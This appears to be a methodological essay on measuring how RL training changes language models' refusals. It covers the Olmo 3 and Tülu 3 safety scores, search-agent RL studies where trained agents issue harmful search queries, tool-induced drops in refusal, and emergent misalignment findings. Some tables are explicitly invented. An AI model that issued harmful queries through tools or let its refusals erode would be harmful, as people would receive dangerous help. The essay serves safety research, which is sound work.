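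Rewarding answers by coin flip also produces updates of a different size from those in the main arm. A group of answers with identical scores gives GRPO no learning signal. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be correct 66% of the time. With coin flips, all eight scores agree only 0.8% of the time, so the random-reward arm gets many more updates from easy problems. Recipes such as Olmo 3's add another mismatch by replacing groups that have identical scores, which leaves the main arm training mostly on problems of middling difficulty. A closer control scores the answers properly and then shuffles the scores within each group. This keeps the number of rewarded answers the same, at least until the two arms start to differ in ability.

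### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, stage by stage

Few developers publish a safety score for every stage of training, but *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) does, as do the Olmo 3 developers. A higher score means a safer model, but scores may not be comparable between the two model families.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Change during RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | +1.2 |
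| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | +3.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, 750 steps | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | +3.5 |
| The same run, 2,300 steps | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 | +18.3 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | +0.6 |

The safety scores of the smaller Tülu 3 models fell slightly during RL, from 87.2 to 85.5 at 8 billion parameters and from 89.0 to 88.3 at 70 billion. If the 32-billion-parameter Think model is counted at 750 steps, four of the seven models improved and three got worse.

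Much more than the training algorithm changed between stages. The next table shows this for Olmo 3 Think.

| Stage | Source of the answers | Labelled safety data | What the training favours | How the developers chose the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Mostly other models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | 4.0% | Imitating the answers | Merged two checkpoints after benchmarks and informal tests |
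| DPO | Pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | 5.9% | The larger model's answer | Varied learning rate and data size, then used benchmarks and informal tests |
| RL | The model itself, up to 32,000 tokens | None | Correct answers, or a high grade from a language model for chat; no KL penalty | At 32B, released after 750 steps, then continued to 2,300, when computing resources ran out |

The difference between the DPO and RL columns reflects the whole RL stage for that particular model. It includes the effects of the new prompts, the chat grader, the longer outputs and the choice of checkpoint, so it can't be attributed to verifiable rewards alone. For the Instruct models, the DPO column is also an uncertain baseline, because RL started from two candidates and the published DPO score may not belong to the one that led to the final model.

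Most of the changes are also too small to generalise from. The table shows one training run per model, and the three runs behind each 7-billion-parameter Olmo score are repeated evaluations of the same trained model. If safety scores varied between training runs as much as in the first worked example, every change except the one at 2,300 steps would fall within the margin of 3.9 points. The evaluation noise is also unknown, because *Olmo 3* gives standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.5 points for its other benchmarks but none for the safety score.

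The audit by Latif and colleagues provides a second measurement for the 7-billion-parameter models. In the Think model, RL lowered unsafe answers by 4.6 points on SORRY-Bench and by 2.9 on AILuminate, from 18.2% to 15.3%, which fits the developers' improved score. In the Instruct model, unsafe answers fell by 1.4 points on SORRY-Bench and rose by 0.9 on AILuminate, both changes of about one standard error or less, while the developers' score got worse. The Think model probably became safer during RL, but it is unclear whether the Instruct model became safer or less safe.

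The late rise in the 32-billion-parameter Think model is the best candidate for a real RL effect. The score increased by 14.8 points over 1,550 further steps of the same run on the same data, so SFT, DPO and a new data mix can't explain it. It is unclear which part of RL caused the rise. The chat grader may have preferred cautious answers. The RL run on general chat alone ended with many more unsafe answers, but it started from the base model, which had not learned to refuse, so the same grader could have had a different effect on it. Other possible causes are any refusals among the Tülu 3 reference answers, longer reasoning, and instruction following, which also improved sharply over those steps. Repeating the run without the chat prompts would test the grader and the reference answers together.

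### Comparing separately released models

Comparing finished models can mislead about the effect of RL, even when the difference between them is statistically solid. Latif and colleagues found that the final 7-billion-parameter Think model gave more unsafe answers than the final Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench (95% interval 1.2 to 6.2) and 5.6 on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). These gaps had narrowed during the RL stage, from 6.9 and 9.3 points, so they do not show that RL for reasoning harms safety.

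The two models also differ in many other ways. Safety prompts made up 10.3% of the DPO data for Instruct and 5.9% for Think. RL allowed answers of up to 8,000 tokens for Instruct and 32,000 for Think, while the audit used limits of 1,024 and 12,000. Latif and colleagues say that their comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning training, even though the two models come from one developer, share a base and have published data. Comparisons between models from different developers are even less likely to isolate it, which is the weakness in the contrast Cho and colleagues draw between their RLVR and SFT models.

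Tests of released models can still show which of two models is safer to use under stated test conditions. They can also disprove universal claims. For example, the 32-billion-parameter Think model is a counterexample to the idea that RL without a safety category in its data always makes a model less safe. If a developer releases both the starting checkpoint and the RL-trained model, outsiders can also measure how that RL stage changed the model.

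Estimating the average effect of RL requires new training runs. The data, code and intermediate checkpoints for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are public, so other researchers can train the missing control arms from the same starting point. This would take considerable time, since one RL run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took about six days on the developers' improved system. The developers had already trained that model once on an older system and describe the two runs' performance as similar, but they give no separate safety score for the repeat.

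## What would show that a particular mechanism caused the change?

Matched control arms can show which part of an RL recipe changed refusals, but not how. Suppose refusals fall when the reward depends on correct answers and stay the same when it doesn't. The model may have learned to attempt every request, or that reward may just have moved its weights further from where they started. Choosing between these explanations requires an experiment for which they predict different results.

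### Three mechanisms and what they predict

Under a completion mechanism, RL rewards the model for finishing tasks, and the model generalizes this to harmful requests. Under a drift mechanism, any long training moves the model away from the checkpoint that learned to refuse, which weakens refusals regardless of the reward. Under a relocation mechanism, the model learns to use a tool and takes the harmful step in a tool call, such as a search query, where it never learned to refuse.

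| Mechanism | Intervention that should remove the effect | Intervention that should leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Shuffling the rewards among the answers to each prompt | Comparing real and shuffled rewards at the same distance from the starting checkpoint |
| Drift | Keeping the model close to the starting checkpoint | Shuffling the rewards, if the model still moves as far |
| Relocation | Refusal training that covers tool calls, or removing the tool at test time | Shuffling the rewards, if the model still learns to use the tool |

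The last column matters because an intervention that removes the effect under every mechanism doesn't show which one caused it. For example, a strong KL penalty limits drift, but it also slows learning of the task, so it would weaken completion too. The mechanisms can also act together. Cho and colleagues' covariance bound concerns only completion, since it ties any change in safety to a correlation with success. If a recipe adds several loss terms together, as Sahu and Pandey's did, each term needs its own experimental arm.

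If relocation is the mechanism, a tool should be able to lower refusals without any RL. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found this in ordinary chat models given access to Wikipedia or the web. On some bias tests, these agents refused less often than versions of the same models with refusals deliberately removed. A before-and-after study of a search agent therefore has to give the starting checkpoint the same tool.

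A plausible mechanism can also fail when tested against a good control. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 4.3% of the time after 180 steps, depending on the seed, compared with 0% for the untouched model. In three runs of a control arm labelled "educational", the rate was 4.5% to 7.3%. Comparing only with the untouched model would have made the insecure code look like the cause.

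### The search-agent experiments

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Is Unsafe*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt so far to trace a safety change after RL to a mechanism. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia or the web. The first version used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older RL algorithm in which a second network estimates how much reward to expect. The 2026 revision, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, added GRPO and models of up to 32 billion parameters, and expanded the test from 299 to 871 harmful requests.

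The reward combined two of the candidate mechanisms, learning to use the tool and learning to answer correctly. A correct answer in the required format received 1.0, a wrong answer in that format received 0.2 or 0.3, and a response with no answer and no valid format received nothing. Because the format included a search, the model was rewarded for searching and then answering, even when the answer was wrong. Separating the two mechanisms would require an arm trained with the format reward alone.

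The judge, a language model called Prometheus, graded each response from 1 to 5 for refusal and for safety, and graded each search query for safety. Yang and colleagues rescaled these grades to a range of 0 to 100. The results are therefore average grades, not refusal rates, although they call them rates in the abstracts of both versions.

Two people graded 100 responses to check the judge. Their grades had rank correlations of at least 0.82 with the judge's, but they graded more strictly, giving an average answer-safety score of 70 compared with the judge's 75. The judge sometimes mistook a reworded search for a refusal. All 100 responses came from one RL-trained model in one condition, so the check can't show whether the judge made the same errors on the starting checkpoint.

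On plain requests, refusal grades barely changed with Wikipedia search, going from 91.8 to 92.5 for Qwen and from 96.2 to 97.1 for Llama. With web search, Qwen's grade fell from 95.8 to 91.1, but the grade of its starting checkpoint differed by 4 points between the two set-ups.

The grades fell sharply when the response had to begin with a search. The table combines several sets of results to show both checkpoints in both conditions. The ranges cover two ways of making the search come first.

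| Average grade | Starting checkpoint, plain | Starting checkpoint, search first | RL model, plain | RL model, search first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, refusal | 91.8 | 75.3 | 92.5 | 71.8 to 76.7 |
| Qwen, answer safety | 92.5 | 74.8 | 89.5 | 65.4 to 73.1 |
| Qwen, query safety | No searches | 37.0 | 72.3 | 22.7 to 29.4 |
| Llama, refusal | 96.2 | 79.2 | 97.1 | 74.0 to 79.3 |
| Llama, answer safety | 96.9 | 78.1 | 96.2 | 70.9 to 73.2 |
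| Llama, query safety | No searches | 22.5 | 41.3 | 12.6 to 13.5 |

Most of the fall in query safety doesn't come from RL. The RL-trained Qwen's score dropped by as much as 68.6%, from 72.3 to 22.7, but that compares two conditions in the same trained model. The starting checkpoint scored only 37.0 when it had to search first. RL therefore accounts for a drop of about 8 to 14 points in Qwen and 9 or 10 in Llama. When both checkpoints have to search first, their refusal scores differ by at most about 5 points, and in some cases not at all. These gaps are rough because the starting checkpoint's search-first grades come from a separate experiment.

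The headline percentages are also easy to misread. The abstract reports that refusal fell by "up to 41.2%". That figure is a drop of 19.9 points (from 91.1 to 71.2) divided by the gap between the RL-trained instruction-tuned model's score and that of an RL-trained base model (42.8).

Part of the fall in refusal comes from interrupting the refusal, whatever interrupts it. When the response began with an agreeable phrase instead of a search, the RL-trained Qwen's refusal grade fell to between 79.9 and 85.1. Llama's fell to between 78.0 and 84.5, nearly as low as with a search. But Qwen's query safety stayed at 60 or above after an agreeable phrase, so the much larger fall in its query safety after a search does seem specific to searching first.

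These results fit the relocation explanation better than the completion explanation. A model that had learned to complete every task should also refuse fewer plain requests, and these models didn't. But the starting checkpoint already had most of the same weakness, so RL made the queries only moderately worse.

### An internal direction and a penalty on it

Yang and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the model. They recorded Qwen's hidden states when a search began, then subtracted the average for ordinary responses to harmful requests from the average for responses that had to search first. The result is a direction along which harmful searching differs from safer searching. For Llama, they used a direction based on prompts because the model searched too rarely to supply enough ordinary cases.

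They tested the direction by pushing the starting checkpoint's hidden states along it. Without any push, 78 of 267 search queries were safe. A push towards the safer end at layer 14 raised this to 158, often by turning the query into one about legal consequences or ethics, and a weaker push the other way lowered it to 67. The direction was nearly perpendicular to the one associated with refusing. Pushing along the refusal direction produced even more safe queries (178), but only because the model wrote refusals into the search box. The experiment is good evidence that the new direction can control what the model searches for. The effect size is probably somewhat exaggerated, since it is the best result from several layers and strengths.

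During RL, successive checkpoints moved towards the harmful end, and safety got worse within as few as 50 steps. Yang and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the reward. A frozen copy of the starting checkpoint processes each training response up to the point where a search begins. If its hidden state there leans towards the harmful end, the penalty lowers the reward in proportion. All the training questions were harmless. The penalty applied to about 65% of Qwen's queries in the first 25 steps and to under 1% by step 50.

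After training with the penalty, query safety in the search-first condition was 39.7 for Qwen and 24.8 for Llama, slightly above the starting checkpoints' 37.0 and 22.5. So the penalty restored safety to about its level before RL, which was already low.

### How far this evidence goes

The study's main strength is that it covers 16 configurations, which differ in model, size, algorithm and type of search, though each had only one training seed. Yang and colleagues argue that the consistency of the results rules out a lucky seed. This is reasonable for the direction of the effect, because chance would have had to push many separate runs the same way. The size of the effect in any one configuration is much less certain. If query safety has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, a single run that shows a 10-point effect of RL is only two standard deviations from zero.

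An intervention such as the penalty experiment is normally stronger evidence than a correlation, but the penalised runs differed from the main GRPO runs in several other ways. The KL coefficient was ten times as large (0.01 instead of 0.001), and each step used 32 questions instead of 512. The penalised runs processed 6,400 questions in 200 steps, whereas the main runs processed 25,600 in their first 50. Less training and a stronger pull towards the starting checkpoint could have preserved safety even without the penalty on the direction. The right comparison is a run with the same settings but no penalty.

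Penalizing an unrelated direction would show whether this particular direction matters. Yang and colleagues tested a random one, but their filter ignores hidden states on the harmless side, which reduced that penalty to zero. The penalty never affected training, so at best this arm shows what happens without one. A fair control would scale the random penalty until it applied as often, and reduced reward as much, as the real one.

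The penalty is also an indirect test of the mechanism, because it depends on how the frozen checkpoint represents the trained model's text and doesn't constrain the trained model's own hidden states. Its success shows that the effect of discouraging certain text during harmless searches carries over to harmful requests. This is useful and not obvious, but it doesn't show that the shift in the trained model's hidden states produced the harmful queries.

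### When a mediator moves with the outcome

A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces its effect, as RL might lower refusals by shifting an internal direction. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) surveys research on the inner workings of neural networks as a search for such variables. Let Y(a, m) be the refusal rate when the training is a (0 for none, 1 for RL) and the experimenter holds the mediator at m. Let M(0) and M(1) be the values the mediator takes by itself before and after RL. The total effect then splits into two parts:

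Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

The first bracket is the indirect effect, which passes through the mediator, and the second is the direct effect, which bypasses it. Y(1, M(0)) never occurs naturally. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (2024) calls such a quantity a nested counterfactual because it combines the outcome under one treatment with the mediator under another.

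Suppose refusals fall from 92% to 80% after RL. The researcher resets the RL model's value along the direction to its old value on every prompt, and refusals rise to 89%. On this measure, the direction accounts for 9 of the 12 points lost. The researcher then gives the starting checkpoint the RL model's values along the direction, and refusals fall only to 90%. The shift alone lowers refusals by just 2 points, so most of its effect depends on something else that RL changed. A paper that ran only one of these experiments could describe the direction as the main cause or as a minor one, depending on which it ran.

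Without such an intervention, the researcher has to assume that the mediator and the outcome have no other common cause. *Causal mediation analysis in presence of multiple mediators uncausally related* (2018) explains that this assumption rules out even common causes created by the treatment. RL can easily create one. For example, if it makes reasoning longer, and longer reasoning both shifts the direction and leads to compliance, the direction will track refusals closely even if it doesn't affect them. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multi-dimensional and Indirectly Observed Mediators* (2023) notes that the usual form of this assumption can't be tested directly on observed data.

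Changing the direction can also damage the model in ways unrelated to what the direction represents, so the researcher should repeat the intervention with random directions of the same size. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), a study of web agents' task success, used a similar control. It compared the effect of restoring the attention parameters to their initial values with the effect of restoring 24 random sets of other parameters of the same total size. If the real intervention has a larger effect than all 24 random ones, the p-value is 1/25, or 0.04. Such controls need no extra training when they are applied at test time.

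Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, found that returning a suspected mediator to normal did not always restore safety. They used supervised fine-tuning on harmless reasoning examples, not RL. Harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7-billion version. They then penalised movement along a direction that separates refusing from complying, in the layers where it seemed most relevant. Harmful answers fell to 11.3% in the 7-billion model. In the 3-billion model, safety did not recover, even though movement in those layers shrank almost to nothing.

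Zhu and colleagues found that the shift had persisted in later layers. When they extended the penalty from 7 layers to 14, harmful answers fell to 10.0%. Their explanation that the model compensated elsewhere is plausible, but they extended the penalty only after the 7-layer version failed, and each result comes from one training seed. The successful penalty in the 7-billion-parameter model is also hard to interpret, because it worked mainly by making the model less likely to reason at length, and the harmful answers were concentrated in responses with long reasoning.

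Across prompts in that study, the size of the shift had a modest rank correlation with the change in harmfulness, 0.475 in the smaller model and 0.277 in the larger. The positive sign supports the claim that shifts away from safety go with more harm only if the change was calculated as harmfulness before training minus harmfulness after it. Training on the same kind of data made Gemma 3 4B safer (harmful answers fell from 12.7% to 5.0%), which counts against the idea that drift always weakens refusals.

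Correlations across checkpoints are even weaker evidence. A researcher might save 20 checkpoints from one run and find a correlation of −0.9 between the shift in a direction and the refusal rate. The p-value would be below one in a million if the checkpoints were independent, but checkpoints from one run don't count as 20 independent runs. Anything that rises steadily during training, including response length, task score and the step number, would also correlate with a falling refusal rate.

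It is more informative to check whether separate runs with a larger final shift also lost more refusals. With ten runs, the correlation must exceed 0.63 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Even a significant correlation could be due to a third factor that varies between runs.

### A two-by-two experiment

Adding changes one at a time, while keeping the earlier ones, can leave the cause unclear. To learn why larger models did more harm in one simulated setting and less in another, Eshuijs and colleagues started with the general-purpose chatbot setting and gave the chatbot the role of a therapist, then added descriptions of vulnerable users, then removed differences in the users' writing style. The therapist role alone removed the link between model size and harm, but the results resembled those in the life-coach setting only after the third step. They conclude that the role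 and the writing style were both necessary. Showing that the role was necessary would require another arm that changed the writing style without adding the role. A factorial design would include that arm because it tests every combination of changes.

For a search agent, a simple factorial design would cross the outcome reward (on or off) with the KL penalty (low or high). All four conditions start from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint, use the same questions, search tool and number of steps, and keep a small reward for valid search format so that every model learns to search. The rest of the reward depends on correctness when the outcome reward is on. To turn the outcome reward off, the software shuffles the correctness scores among the answers to each question.

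Deleting the outcome reward would be risky if any penalty remained. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents with penalties for breaking rules. When there was also an outcome reward, the penalty cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode over five seeds, at a similar rate of task success. With the penalty alone, success fell to zero in every run, because the safest policy was to do nothing. An agent like that might appear to refuse everything.

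The table gives invented predictions for the refusal rate on plain requests, if the starting checkpoint refuses 92%.

| Cell | Completion | Drift | Relocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward on, low KL penalty | 82% | 82% | 92% |
| Outcome reward on, high KL penalty | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| Outcome reward off, low KL penalty | 92% | 82% | 92% |
| Outcome reward off, high KL penalty | 92% | 90% | 92% |

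Completion and drift make similar predictions whenever the outcome reward is on, so varying only the KL penalty would hardly separate them. The third row does separate them. As a test of relocation, each model and the starting checkpoint also answer the same requests in the search-first condition and after an agreeable phrase. Relocation predicts a larger loss of safety after a search than after the phrase in all four cells.

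If refusal rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, 12 runs per cell (48 in all) give 80% power to detect an average effect of 3.3 points for either factor, a difference of 4.7 points between two cells, or an interaction of 6.6 points. If refusal rates vary as much as admissions of failure did in the study by Feng and colleagues, the smallest detectable difference between two cells is about 22 points.

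Four hundred prompts are enough because, with the variance components used earlier, prompts and decoding add 0.75 squared points to each run's variance, while training adds 16.

The analysis treats each run as one observation:

y = b₀ + b₁R + b₂K + b₃RK + error

Here y is the run's refusal rate, R is 1 if the outcome reward is on, and K is 1 if the KL penalty is low. Suppose the average refusal rates, in the order of the table, are 82%, 90%, 91% and 92%. The outcome reward lowers refusals by 5.5 points (95% interval 3.2 to 7.8) when averaged over both levels of the KL penalty. The low KL penalty lowers them by 4.5 points (2.2 to 6.8) when averaged over both rewards. A reader who saw only these averages would conclude that both factors reduce refusals.

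However, the interaction between the outcome reward and the low KL penalty is −7 points (−11.7 to −2.3). With the outcome reward off, the low KL penalty changes refusals by only −1 point (−4.3 to +2.3), and this interval excludes the 8-point fall expected from drift. With the low KL penalty, turning on the outcome reward lowers refusals by 9 points (5.7 to 12.3). These results favour completion over drift, as long as the models trained on shuffled rewards moved about as far from the starting checkpoint as the others. If they barely moved, their results can't show whether drift lowers refusals.

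The researcher therefore has to measure that distance on harmful requests as well as training questions, because the usual KL penalty applies only to the training questions. Even there, the penalty may not prevent a yes-or-no choice from changing. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows that when a model chooses whether to answer or abstain, the penalty's pull is proportional to p(1 − p)(v − v₀). For refusals, p is the current probability of refusing, v is its log-odds, and v₀ is the starting log-odds. If refusal starts at 95%, this expression has a size of 0.74 when refusal has fallen to 50%, but only 0.07 when it has fallen to 1%. A high penalty can also keep the model from learning. In the web-agent study, no task changed from success to failure or back in the arms that the KL penalty had rescued. A model that learned nothing would keep its refusals under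 any mechanism.

If refusals fell as much with shuffled rewards as with real ones, that would be evidence against completion. Each difference between two cells has a margin of error of 3.3 points, so this design could show that the two drops are similar only to within about 5 points. Evidence against drift would be that models trained on shuffled rewards moved just as far from the starting checkpoint but kept their refusals, or that models that stayed close to it lost them. Evidence against relocation would be that safety fell as much after an agreeable phrase as after a search. If the starting checkpoint lost as much safety in the search-first condition as the RL models did, relocation could still be real, but RL would not have caused it.

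## What should a study report, and what may it then claim?

Few research groups can afford 48 training runs to test a mechanism. A smaller study is still worth publishing if its claim is no broader than its evidence supports. The number of runs a claim needs depends on the effect's size relative to σ, the standard deviation of refusal rates between runs. The table therefore gives most effects as multiples of σ and assumes 80% power.

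| Claim | Evidence needed | Smallest effect it would detect |
|---|---|---|
| This trained model refuses less than its starting checkpoint | One run, with both checkpoints tested on the same prompts | Depends on the prompts, not on σ (3.4 points in the first worked example) |
| This recipe lowers refusals on average | Several complete runs from the same checkpoint | 3.3σ with three runs, 1.7σ with five, 1.0σ with ten |
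| This part of the recipe causes the fall | As many runs again in a matched arm without that part | 2.0σ with five runs per arm, 1.2σ with twelve |
| This mechanism explains the fall | A factorial or targeted intervention on which rival mechanisms disagree | An interaction of 1.7σ with twelve runs in each of four cells |
| RL lowers refusals in general | Several recipes and starting models, each counted once | About 14 points with six models that vary as much as those of Cho and colleagues |

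Verma gives a similar table for accuracy, but it starts from the observed gain, which is probably an overestimate if a researcher reports it because it is large. The confidence interval is a better guide than the observed gain.

A claim about particular models needs no repeated training. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared refusals with and without tools in seven released models on three test sets. On one set, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 228 requests only when it had no tools and 96 only when it had them. All 21 McNemar tests were significant and would remain so after Holm's correction. This is strong evidence that these seven models refuse less when they have tools.

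To credit a training method with a change in refusals, a study has to rule out both luck in training and other differences between the models. OpenAI's *path to astra* attributes more robust refusals to new training techniques, and reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Luck in training is unlikely to explain a gap of 32.5 points. Even if the standard deviation across training seeds were 5 points, two single runs would typically differ by only about 7. But the two models belong to different generations, so we can't tell from these figures alone which change in training was responsible.

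### What a reader needs to check a result

A reader who wants to check a before-and-after result needs:

- the score of every run in every arm, and of the starting checkpoint
- every run that crashed, diverged or stopped early, with its last measured refusal rate
- what the seed controlled, and the hardware and software versions
- the rule for stopping and for choosing a checkpoint, and when the researchers fixed it
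- the full data mix at each stage, including any safety examples
- the exact chat template and system prompt
- the temperature, other sampling settings, length limit and number of samples per prompt
- the judge's version, instructions and cutoff, and its error rates on each checkpoint
- the response and label for each prompt, from each run
- the unit behind each interval, such as the prompt or the training run

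Leaving out failed runs can inflate the average refusal rate, because those runs may be the least safe ones. Suppose twelve runs start, ten finish with an average refusal rate of 88%, and two diverge after their rates have dropped to 50%. The average across all twelve is 82%.

Small technical details can matter as much as the training. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under several reasonable set-ups, which differed in chat template, numerical precision and the characters the attack could use. The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of requests with a system message and 47% without one. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with API access without a system prompt. Writing only "default settings" in a report leaves out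 these details.

Software can also change between two measurements. When one result would not reproduce, Verma first suspected the seed, then traced the problem to an updated library. Verma now records the model revision, the versions of the main software and a fingerprint of the evaluation script for each run. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that one model's score on a mathematics competition varied by up to 8% between computing clusters, and they recommend releasing code, prompts and outputs. For refusal tests, researchers can publish all the labels and share the most dangerous responses only on request.

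The label on an interval can mislead too. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tests multilingual safety training with many translations and rewordings of each source prompt. It correctly bases its intervals on whole families of related prompts. But the paper calls the source prompts "seeds", so a reader could think the intervals cover variation between training runs.

Researchers should also name the main outcome before training. Verma compared four ways to stabilise RL in one type of model. One method led on held-out accuracy at step 40, and another on the highest training reward within 100 steps. A refusal study offers even more choices of outcome, because it can use several judges, prompt sets and templates.

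An invented results paragraph for a study with a matched control could read:

> Eleven RL runs that rewarded correct answers started from one checkpoint, and ten finished. The starting checkpoint refused 92.0% of 400 harmful requests. The ten trained models refused 86.1% on average (range 79.5% to 91.0%), a change of −5.9 points (95% interval −8.8 to −3.0, with the training run as the unit of analysis). The eleventh run diverged at step 140, when it refused 71%. Ten control runs with shuffled rewards refused 91.2% on average, 5.1 points more than the ten models rewarded for correct answers (1.3 to 8.9). The judge's error rates, checked against hand labels, were similar in all arms. Rewarding correct answers therefore lowered refusals in this recipe, from this checkpoint and under this template, but the experiment did not test why.

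### How to claim that nothing changed

A non-significant result may only reflect a small study, so a claim that refusals stayed the same needs a different test. The researcher has to decide how large a change would matter before seeing the results.

Suppose the largest tolerable change in the refusal rate is 3 points. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out both a fall and a rise of more than 3 points, each at the 5% level. They do if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two one-sided tests leaves 5% in one tail. A non-inferiority test checks only the harmful direction, which here is a fall, so only the lower end of the interval has to be above −3. This supports the claim that RL did not weaken refusals by more than 3 points, although a large rise might mean that the model has started to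 refuse harmless requests.

The table applies the equivalence test to three invented studies. Each compares trained models with a fixed starting checkpoint. In all three, the standard deviation between runs is 4 points and noise from the prompts is negligible.

| Runs | Average change | 90% interval | Ordinary test at 5% | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.5 | −4.3 to +3.3 | Not significant | Unclear |
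| 10 | −0.5 | −2.8 to +1.8 | Not significant | Any average change is smaller than 3 points |
| 40 | −1.5 | −2.6 to −0.4 | Significant | Refusals fell, but by less than 3 points |

The first two studies have the same average and would both report "no significant change", but only the second supports a claim of equivalence. The second study also needed some luck to pass the equivalence test. If the true change is zero, a study needs 17 runs for an 80% chance of passing, or six if the standard deviation is 2 points. If RL truly lowers refusals by 1 point, a study needs 27 runs at the original standard deviation for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority.

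A study needs to justify its margin, because the significance of a 3-point fall in the refusal rate can vary greatly with the starting rate. If every response that isn't a refusal is harmful, a fall from 92% to 89% raises harmful responses by more than a third, from 8% to 11%, while a fall from 98% to 95% more than doubles them, from 2% to 5%.

*SafeStart* used a 3-point margin to test whether a faster way of running a model weakened its refusals. Rerunning the unchanged models with the prompts in a different order moved the rate of harmful answers by up to 2.75 points, so a much smaller margin would have been hard to use. In a final test on 889 new requests, with the analysis fixed in advance, harmful answers rose by 0.6 to 2.6 points in three models, and only two passed the non-inferiority test. The prompt was the right unit of analysis because the faster method, unlike RL, left the weights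 unchanged.

Whether Cho and colleagues can claim that RLVR maintains safety depends on what counts as one observation. Their published interval for the change in harmful compliance, −4.1 to −2.3 points, would easily pass a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin. If each of their six models counts as one observation, the 90% interval runs from −11.2 to +4.6 points and fails the test because its upper end exceeds the margin.

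Even a successful equivalence test covers only the average across runs. If none of ten runs loses its refusals, the recipe could still cause that loss in up to 26% of runs, at 95% confidence. A study should therefore report its worst run as well as the average.

### If repeated runs cost too much

The cost objection is serious. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite work by Jordan and colleagues (2024) suggesting that reliable benchmarking of RL methods is computationally infeasible. Cost can limit even supervised fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, at $37.95 per model with one dataset and $17.42 with the other, and repeated the training only with the cheaper one. Beyer and colleagues want more rigorous tests, but concede that small samples are enough when an effect is large and that machine learning has advanced quickly despite noisy measurements.

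These are good arguments against requiring ten runs in every paper, but they don't justify a claim about a recipe based on one run, because the researcher can always make the narrower claim about one model. Skipping repeats also leaves some of the work to other people. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated a set of RL-trained models whose developers had reported accuracy gains of 10 to 15 points, and found no significant improvement over the starting model. The problem was noisy testing, which takes much less compute to repeat than training.

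Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh single runs of five models against five runs of one model. Five runs of one model are better for a claim about a particular recipe, but single runs of five models may be better for a claim about RL in general, since their spread reflects both the choice of model and the randomness of training.

There are also several ways to make repeats cheaper, and each has a weakness.

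A group can run the full design on a small model, then train the large one once or twice to see whether the result is similar. But the effect and its spread across seeds may differ in the large model. Eshuijs and colleagues found that larger models did less harm in one setting and more in another.

**Shared checkpoints.** Researchers can start every run from the same public checkpoint and repeat only the RL stage if their claim is limited to that checkpoint. Sharing part of the RL run as well is riskier. Suppose ten runs share the first half of RL training and then split, which saves 45% of the training steps. If the standard deviation between full runs is 4 points and each half contributes equally to the variance, the standard error of the average is 3.0 points, compared with 1.3 for ten separate runs. That is less precise than the average of two separate runs. A researcher who treated the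 ten branches as independent would calculate a standard error of only 0.9 from the spread among them.

Studies with few runs have wide intervals mainly because they estimate σ poorly, and pooling estimates from similar studies can narrow those intervals. If eight earlier studies had each published three runs of similar recipes, a new study with three runs could combine all nine estimates. With a pooled standard deviation of 4 points, its 95% margin would shrink from 9.9 points to 4.9. A study with only one run could use the earlier estimates to report a margin of 8.5 points. Pooling assumes that all these recipes have the same σ. If the new recipe's σ were twice the pooled value, the nominal 95% interval for three runs would contain the true effect only about 70% of the time. Published standard deviations for different behaviours range from under 1 point to 25, so pooling makes sense only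 for closely matched recipes and tests.

In a sequential design, a researcher trains a few runs at a time and stops once the answer is clear, which saves the most runs when the effect is large. But repeated testing raises the total false-positive rate, to about 14% for five evenly spaced tests at the 5% level. Pocock's method, a standard correction, keeps the total at 5% by lowering the p-value threshold to about 0.016 for each of the five tests. Studies that stop early still tend to overestimate the effect, and training in batches takes longer than training every run at once.

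Sequential designs are probably the best choice for a single research group that expects a large effect. Pooling could help the field more, but only if researchers publish every run's score.

### What conferences and laboratories ask for or disclose

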